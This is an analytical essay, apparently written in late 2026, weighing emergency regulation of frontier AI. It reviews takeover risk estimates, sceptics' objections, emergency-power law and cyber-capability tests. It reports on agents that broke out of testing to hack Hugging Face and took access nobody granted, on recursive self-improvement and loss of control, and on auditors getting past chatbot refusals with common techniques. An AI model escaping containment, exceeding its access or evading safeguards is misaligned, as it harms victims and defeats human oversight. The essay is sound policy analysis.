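He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of coordination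 are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He thinks that calls to slow down "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

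This is a good account of when a slowdown helps alignment researchers, but it is less convincing as a judgment of the letter. The signatories also wanted time for governments to create regulators and rules, which governments could do without better models to study. If Barnett is right, 2023 would also have been a better year than 2026 to start tracking chips, since there were fewer to find.

### Christiano's warning

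Christiano headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute before he joined OpenAI's board. In his statement on joining, he explains the causal steps in more detail than Amodei does in his essay. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. Shortages of computing power and diminishing returns might slow this loop. He considers the evidence very uncertain, but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the industry has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be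 superintelligence before anyone had solved alignment.

In a footnote, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He warned that these numbers were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

Christiano's language became stronger in November. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that he told the audience at a lecture in Toronto that recent events were roughly what "we might expect to see shortly before something really bad would happen". A few days later, he told Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.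 His takeover estimate may not have risen sharply since September, because his earlier figure of 4% was already closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%.

The interview also gives a practical reason for acting before the danger is obvious. Christiano doubts that AI companies could keep their most powerful systems secret. If a company built one and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal it, and the company could no longer go slowly. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research. A company needs that protection in place before its models are dangerous enough to be worth stealing.

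### A speed limit in law

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. requirements to assess risks;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators, the outsiders with employee-like access;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier.

If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the first three measures would still be useful, because companies would still be selling models that can break into networks. The last two would have nothing to slow down, so only the trend can justify them. They are also harder to write into law. Legislators would have to define how much of a company's research AI may do, or how fast a model may improve on the last one, and companies would have strong reason to dispute the measurements.

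Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

Some people who fear the same trend think this position is too complacent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even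 Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

### Could this reasoning justify anything?

If a small chance of a vast harm is reason enough to act, anyone who can imagine a vast enough harm can use it to justify any demand. Nobody can prove them wrong, because the harm is always still to come. Learned Hand's formula had this weakness when courts applied it to the Communist Party, whose leaders went to prison over the threat of a revolution that never began.

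Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly complains that journalists and other non-technical people take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate because of his job. Yet nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one.

Gold is right that such a number is not a measurement, and Christiano concedes this about his own. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no record of successful predictions either, and no one can wait to observe an extinction before taking the possibility seriously. The lack of a track record is a reason to distrust every precise figure, including low ones, so the decision has to depend on how good the reasons are.

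Unlike a made-up fear, the AI case rests partly on events that have already happened, and other parts of it can be checked within a year or two. Amodei's argument would be much weaker if new models stopped attacking targets without permission, or if automated research failed to speed up progress. People who want governments to act on a trend should be willing to say in advance which findings would weaken their case.

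The reasoning also supports some measures far better than others. The op-ed on missed warnings concedes that not every warning deserves drastic action, and its weekly council would be worth having even if catastrophe were unlikely. Barnett's chip tracking needs a somewhat stronger case. He notes that a government needs largely the same monitoring to slow AI down as to halt it. That would help if a halt became necessary, but it should worry anyone who thinks a government might order one for bad reasons. A permanent ban on superintelligence, which Casar demanded after the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger, requires much more confidence in the forecast than either the council or chip tracking.

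Delay can do permanent harm as well. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any slowdown means some people will die whom faster progress would have saved. He wants to slow down anyway, because he expects progress to remain fast and thinks an uncontrolled system could do far more damage than a delay of a year or two.

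## The case against emergency action

On 19 September 2026, a week after Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, President Trump promised on social media that his government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry. He said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with bad uses of AI. Lind (2026) quotes the post in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* and considers the position rational. A few days later, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, according to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*. Frazier (2026) recalls in *The End of the AI Binary* that Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar position at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he dismissed concerns about AI safety.

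Trump's main reason for opposing emergency action is that America must win the AI race. Other opponents have better reasons. Some think the evidence of a coming catastrophe is too weak. Some worry more about what governments would do with emergency powers. Others think AI is already doing serious harm and that talk of extinction distracts from it. These arguments don't depend on each other. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, accepts the evidence about hacking but still opposes emergency powers, while Natasha Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, objects to AI companies for what they are doing now.

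### From a capability to a harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without escaping human control. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can stay in charge of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

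Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent methods that make models more capable, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use them. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big economic effects to take decades. A high score on a capability test is therefore weak evidence of what a model will soon do in the world.

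The argument that slow adoption limits harm is stronger for jobs than for attacks. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy a system, check it and retrain its staff, but a criminal needs only an account or a copy of the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption could even increase the danger if attackers adopt new tools before defenders do.

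For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They would put most defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. Software companies can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

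"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting who may develop AI, partly because that would concentrate the technology in a few companies. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, its worst effects will probably be familiar ones such as inequality, and drastic controls meant for superintelligence would make those "much worse".

But building resilience takes time too. Frazier cites a 2025 inspector general's report that the US Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing its cybersecurity weaknesses. Private companies own between 50 and 85% of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and many run old systems that nobody can patch any more. If repairs take years and new hacking abilities arrive within months, holding back the most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives defenders time to catch up. Resilience also offers little protection against the permanent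 loss of control that Christiano fears, because nobody would be able to recover from it.

In a later lecture to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement has already begun to speed up progress, so they disagree partly about a fact that AI companies can measure, at least roughly.

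Some critics think the argument is already out of date. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that everything depends on whether AI can learn to do whatever a person can, and that people who doubt it now have the burden of proof. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that AI will never manage a particular task. But Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world where AI is far more advanced than today's and much of people's work is controlling it. Their argument depends on institutions keeping that control as models improve, and the July escapes are stronger evidence against this than any benchmark.

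### Small incidents and failed warnings

How much they count depends on how serious the breach was. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the models reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected to a viral post about "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who disliked the language but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must greatly improve testing and containment.

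If ordinary security could have stopped the attack, the companies involved didn't have enough of it. That is worrying, but a law could require better security without giving any official the power to shut a model down.

In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) describes obstacles that a hostile AI would face in causing a catastrophe. Biological weapons are very difficult to make, launching nuclear missiles takes several people, and most large banks keep offline backups. Anyone who predicts extinction should explain how an AI would get past such obstacles. Amodei's September warning is harder to answer this way, because a botnet that took over the internet would need neither a pathogen nor a missile. Backups would help a bank recover its records but would not keep it running during the attack.

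Sharp also distrusts the people giving the warnings. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei said AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and he has put the chance of a catastrophic impact on civilisation at 10–25%. Only the GPT-2 warning has clearly failed, and it did little harm, since OpenAI released the full model about nine months later. It is too early to judge the jobs forecast, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a probability of 10–25%. Sharp also chose only alarms that look foolish now, which is the opposite flaw to that of the Oman Observer's list.

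Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, is a more unusual sceptic. As Wiblin notes, he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. Yet he doubts that it will destroy humanity. He gave a member of Congress three reasons in a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. First, alignment research has gone better than many specialists expected a decade ago. Second, knowledge is scattered, and its owners guard it. For example, a chip manufacturer that uses AI agents will insist that they share nothing with competing factories, which limits what any one system can know. Third, he thinks greater intelligence is extremely useful for solving practical problems, but not infinitely so. He does, however, find it plausible that an AI could design a biological weapon capable of wiping out humanity.

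The chip manufacturer's contract limits the access an agent is given, but the models in July took access nobody had given them. Ball's argument about the release of models has a similar problem. In a debate hosted by Shapira, he said he did not believe that OpenAI, Anthropic or their main competitors would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. His opponent, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained that AI has nothing like the Food and Drug Administration, which checks medicines before companies sell them. Even if Ball is right, the companies' restraint would not help if a model escaped during testing or someone stole it.

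### Powers that outlast the emergency

Someone who accepts all the evidence of danger can still oppose emergency action. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs".

In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier argues that the president has no legal basis for making companies submit models to the government before release. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but Congress did not have such a requirement in mind when it wrote the law. Frazier relies on a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Diamond (2026), in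 *One Emergency After Another*, quotes Jackson's warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

American experience since then supports Jackson. There are 54 national emergencies still in force, up from 30 in 2013, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Some have lasted for decades, including one about Iran. If the president objects, ending an emergency takes a veto-proof majority in Congress, and attempts to end the emergencies over the border wall and tariffs failed. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin think many of these powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

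An emergency declared because of a trend might be especially hard to end. Officials can see when a flood recedes or when an epidemic has fewer patients. But if they restrict AI because of what it may soon do, and nothing bad happens, they can't easily tell whether the restrictions prevented a disaster or none was coming. Officials also have a reason to keep the restrictions, since they will be blamed for any accident that happens after lifting them, but not for a medicine that goes undiscovered while the restrictions are in place.

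Lind's title compares fear of AI extinction to the "Covid panic". The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* develops the comparison. When governments act to prevent a catastrophe, they can describe their failures as necessities, make other people bear the consequences and cite security as a reason for secrecy. They therefore get little of the feedback that would correct their mistakes.

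Covid is more useful as a warning about how long emergency measures last than as evidence that the AI alarm is false. The virus was real and killed more than a million Americans, and in March 2020 governments had to act on rising case numbers, before most of those deaths. But a restriction that makes sense in the first weeks, when nobody knows much, needs a new justification several months later.

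A government could also use emergency powers for other purposes. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. An official who can switch off a model could threaten to do so unless the company changes what it says about the president. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are "very real" and expects governments to take more control of frontier AI. But he fears that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and he wants security measures that also distribute power.

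Dean Ball's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* similarly warns against regulation that national-security officials could capture. He told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to respond. But people can react only to what they know about, and OpenAI's models were in a private test when they escaped. A reactive government therefore needs disclosure rules in place before harm occurs.

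Supporters of emergency powers can answer much of this by writing limits into the law. Another Notice & Comment article defends a general legal test for emergency measures against the charge that its proposers want "autocratic dictates". The article assumes that courts will actively review each measure and that each will have a clear expiration date. In 2022 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommended that a president's emergency declaration lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that Congress vote on every renewal.

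The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and hearings meet part of that standard, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order without asking Congress. If a court had to approve each renewal, the government could still act quickly at first, and an order would be less likely to become permanent through habit.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government can use emergency powers on AI even without such a law. The Progressive (2026) had pointed out in April that the state laws in California and New York provide for continuing oversight, not for a crisis. Frazier dislikes improvised executive action as much as Lieu does, but he wants Congress to set up a vetting process.

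### The harms already here

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, counts data centres and the use of AI in war among the present dangers. She finds it suspicious that the September warnings came just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, similarly thinks AI's problems are "widespread and multiplying" but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

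In *AI will not "launch" again*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) wrote in mid-September that AI would not suddenly take off in the following six months. She was more worried about the congressional election in November, extreme inequality and environmental damage. She argues that governments already struggle to regulate rich corporations and need better ways to share out wealth. She doesn't think "AI" is a good name for these problems.

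Unlike most arguments against emergency action, this one usually calls for more government intervention. It also relies on harms that don't have to be forecast. Local residents can measure a data centre's wastewater, and a military strike on the wrong building kills people whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent.

It is less clear whether talk of extinction distracts people from these harms. Sinha says safety fears have taken over public debate roughly once a year since the 2023 pause letter. But Lennard's own examples suggest people can worry about several things at once, since opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew despite years of such warnings. Congress has less time to spare than the public, and a session spent on banning superintelligence might leave little room for rules on water use or military targeting. But a law requiring companies to report incidents and pay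 for the damage they cause would help with both present and future harms.

Lennard sets aside what technology executives believe and objects to what their warnings let them avoid. She does not try to show that the gravest warnings are wrong. Readers who think extinction is practically impossible will agree that data centres matter more, but those who share Christiano's estimates will want action on both extinction risk and data centres, and she gives them no reason to lower those estimates.

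### Do AI companies profit from alarm?

Lennard calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for the industry. Critics have suggested that a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks such talk helps technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe.

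Fear might also produce rules that suit the largest companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would favour it. A reader of Ball's newsletter alleged that the leading companies want regulation before customers notice that open-weight models are cheaper and good enough.

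The most concrete version of this case concerns who is to blame for the Hugging Face breach, which the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling the agents "rogue" helps OpenAI's defence by drawing attention to the models and away from the managers who decided how to test them. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also blames the company for failing to restrict its agents properly.

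Other facts don't fit the charge well. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell after the September warnings. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The slowdown may have helped its competitors, although OpenAI also had its reputation to repair after letting its agents hack another company. The charge can be made against either side. New Humanist points out that the investor Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven AI regulation, has money in companies that such regulation would affect.

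Motives matter most when someone's word is the only evidence. Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos sound impressive, but Frazier notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested it. The institute found that even unsophisticated attackers could use Mythos for extensive cyberattacks, so Anthropic's motives no longer matter much in judging that claim. Nobody outside the company can check Hubinger's extinction estimate in the same way, so it is reasonable to ask what he stands to gain.

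Even there, a motive doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. It also doesn't explain people like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, reports that Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Ball's own objection is more serious than the charge of greed. He thinks journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to humanity. Predicting extinction requires knowledge of biology, weapons and how governments behave, as well as the knowledge of computing needed to build a model.

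### What the opponents would accept

Most of these writers would accept some regulation, and a few would accept a good deal.

| Author | Would accept | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and help for defenders | Restricting who may develop AI |
| Frazier | A law requiring tests before release, with expiry dates and regular reviews | Vetting by presidential order, and emergency powers used before an emergency |
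| Lind | Existing laws, modified where necessary for each use of AI | One comprehensive AI law, or leaving the industry to regulate itself |
| Dean Ball | Strong biosecurity protections and modest rules on catastrophic risk | Pauses and bans |
| Londono | Light rules aimed at core concerns, and limits on the government's own powers | Heavy regulation |

Frazier's position is closer to Amodei's than their differences over emergency powers suggest. He wants Congress to give federal testers more money and better-paid experts, and to make vetting mandatory. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would reserve new rules for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important work. (FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.) A testing law could qualify, because economists would call it a market failure if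 a model helped criminals attack hospitals and its developer bore none of the cost.

Modest rules are also more politically feasible for now. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that many members of Congress elected in November want strict regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers lighter regulation.

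Lind asks for the least new law. He believes there is no "one" AI to regulate, only a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence. He finds support in Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and has little else in common with Trump. Khan pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products, though she would also pursue new rules.

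But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector while its developer is still testing it, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. The current investigations will show how well existing law deals with such a case. Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the damage, and they deter a company only if it expects to be caught and could pay. They may well be enough for a break-in that reached four accounts, but few companies could compensate the victims if a botnet did damage on the scale Amodei fears.

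## What tests show current models can do

Whether anyone could build a botnet on that scale depends partly on how well AI models can hack, and the most direct evidence of that comes from capability tests. By December 2026, the results of these tests were much more alarming for hacking than for biological weapons.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

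A real attack is much longer, because the attacker has to get from one machine to another and recover when something fails. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt.

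*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and, in 3 of 10 attempts, beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model had reached a similar level. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. If so, a company can't keep a model from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of its training.

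But AISI deliberately left a route through The Last Ones for models to find. A sceptic could fairly say that a model that finds a planted weakness may still fail to break into a network whose owner has tried to remove every weakness.

AISI designed its next major test to answer that objection. Its new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and nobody planted a way in.

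AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, took over the network without human help in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

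The result is unlikely to be luck. A model that could take over this network only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of doing it twelve times in a row. But every run was on the same network, so we can't infer from the streak how many other networks the model could take over.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed, though AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. In the summer, the published tests supported the view that AI could take over badly defended networks but not carefully designed ones. They no longer supported it by mid-November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

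The Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI calls "original and experimental security research". AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. An organisation can protect itself against known techniques by fixing known weaknesses, but this offers less protection against an attacker that can find new ones.

### How close the test was to a real attack

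Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack, and a few made it harder or had mixed effects.

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than attacking with the public product, but similar to using a stolen model |
| No security team was watching | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier than starting from outside, but similar to starting after another intruder has already got in |
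| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder, since they could not look anything up or download tools |

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards that refuse many hacking requests, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened them before launch. Only security professionals approved by the company can use a less restricted version. These precautions seem to be improving. When OpenAI tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that would succeed could be higher or lower than the remaining 8.5%, because a long attack takes many requests, any of which might alert OpenAI, but an attacker can also keep rewording a request until it works.

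Safeguards of this kind are no help if someone steals the model, and a model that escapes during testing may not have them yet.

A more serious limitation is that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but nobody to respond to an alarm. AISI therefore doesn't know whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice something was wrong, though this is less reassuring for an organisation with nobody on duty overnight.

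Because of the setup error, the models could reach more internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of how well they break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version by starting some runs outside the network and others inside. Zero Energy also had no employees, so the models could not get in by tricking one, as real attackers can.

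The result would mean danger to a real company only if an attacker had a foothold in its network and a comparable model whose safeguards were missing or bypassed. The company would also have to fail to react within several hours, and control of the network would have to be enough to do serious harm. All of this is plausible, and the low cost makes it more so. At $168 each, attacks on 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000, and a criminal might need only a few of them to work.

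In June, before the Astra tests, the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that simulations give a limited understanding of real-world use. They noted that a model with a high benchmark score may still not be good at finding and fixing real weaknesses.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, asks them to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels must be only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

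SecurityWeek reported that when OpenAI's own testers examined GPT-6 Astra, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results are evidence that the models meet the second criterion. The first is harder to establish, and Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges are a reason to doubt that the models meet it, so the rating does not mean that Astra can break into every system.

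AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test shows only what a model managed on one network with one set of tools. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

### How long defenders have

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot refuse their requests or close their accounts, and they can remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Turning off safeguards to test GPT-6.2 Astra creates an artificial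 condition, but an open-weight model with the same abilities would normally run without safeguards.

It therefore matters how quickly open-weight models catch up. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months.

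This lag sets defenders a deadline. While only a few companies have a dangerous capability, they can restrict it, and everyone else can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. After an open-weight model catches up, anyone with the hardware can use the capability. Adding the two estimates to the dates when the closed models appeared gives a rough timetable:

| Hacking ability comparable to | Open-weight models arrive, using Epoch AI's lag | Using AISI's lag |
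|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | October to November 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | May to June 2027 | March to June 2027 |

By this estimate, the first deadline has passed. Companies that planned to fix their systems while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public should assume that attackers now have something similar, or soon will. The second deadline is a projection, because it assumes the lag will stay about the same.

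Open-weight models can cause harm even if they are less capable than Astra. When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, the repaired code may be public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, a later Z.ai model, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Outside a test, this is dangerous if an attacker can finish the attack and reach victims before they receive the update. Software companies can reduce the risk by shipping fixes faster, which is much easier than making the model unavailable.

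*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer. Defenders can use AI too, but Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that they could not yet use it as freely as attackers. The Decoder reported that AISI worries the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

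### What four chatbots told government investigators

The tests of Astra left out safeguards, so they cannot show how well the safeguards on public products work. In the audit that Kornbluh cited, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the safeguards on the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, details the plans that each chatbot produced within half a day. Two were for a bomb meant to kill many people. The other two were for physical attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with guns. The plans included specific targets, times and methods, and GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that they were viable.

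Every chatbot resisted at some point, in ways such as refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these obstacles with common techniques, so a determined person without special skills could probably do the same. This is the most useful finding in the report because it applies to products that were publicly available at the time. It is less informative about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released months later with different protections.

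Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO chose the two kinds of attack after talking to experts and randomly assigned each chatbot to only one, so the results can't show which company has the best safeguards. The investigators did not test hacking or biological weapons, although readers could easily mistake the grid attacks for hacking. Kornbluh describes the audit accurately, but the audit is weak support for her claim of an emergency because it didn't measure how much the chatbots would help a real attacker.

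GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. The chatbots put it together in hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it. Measuring the chatbots' uplift would require a second team to plan the same attack with only a search engine.

Faster planning would lead to more attacks only if some people want to carry one out, have the materials and the nerve, and are held back mainly by the difficulty of planning it. Some would-be attackers probably fit this description, since a plan that takes an afternoon demands less commitment than one that takes two months. But we can't tell from the audit how many do, and it stopped at the point where someone would have had to build something.

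### A trial in a biology laboratory

One experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), went beyond planning and tested whether AI helps beginners do the practical work needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

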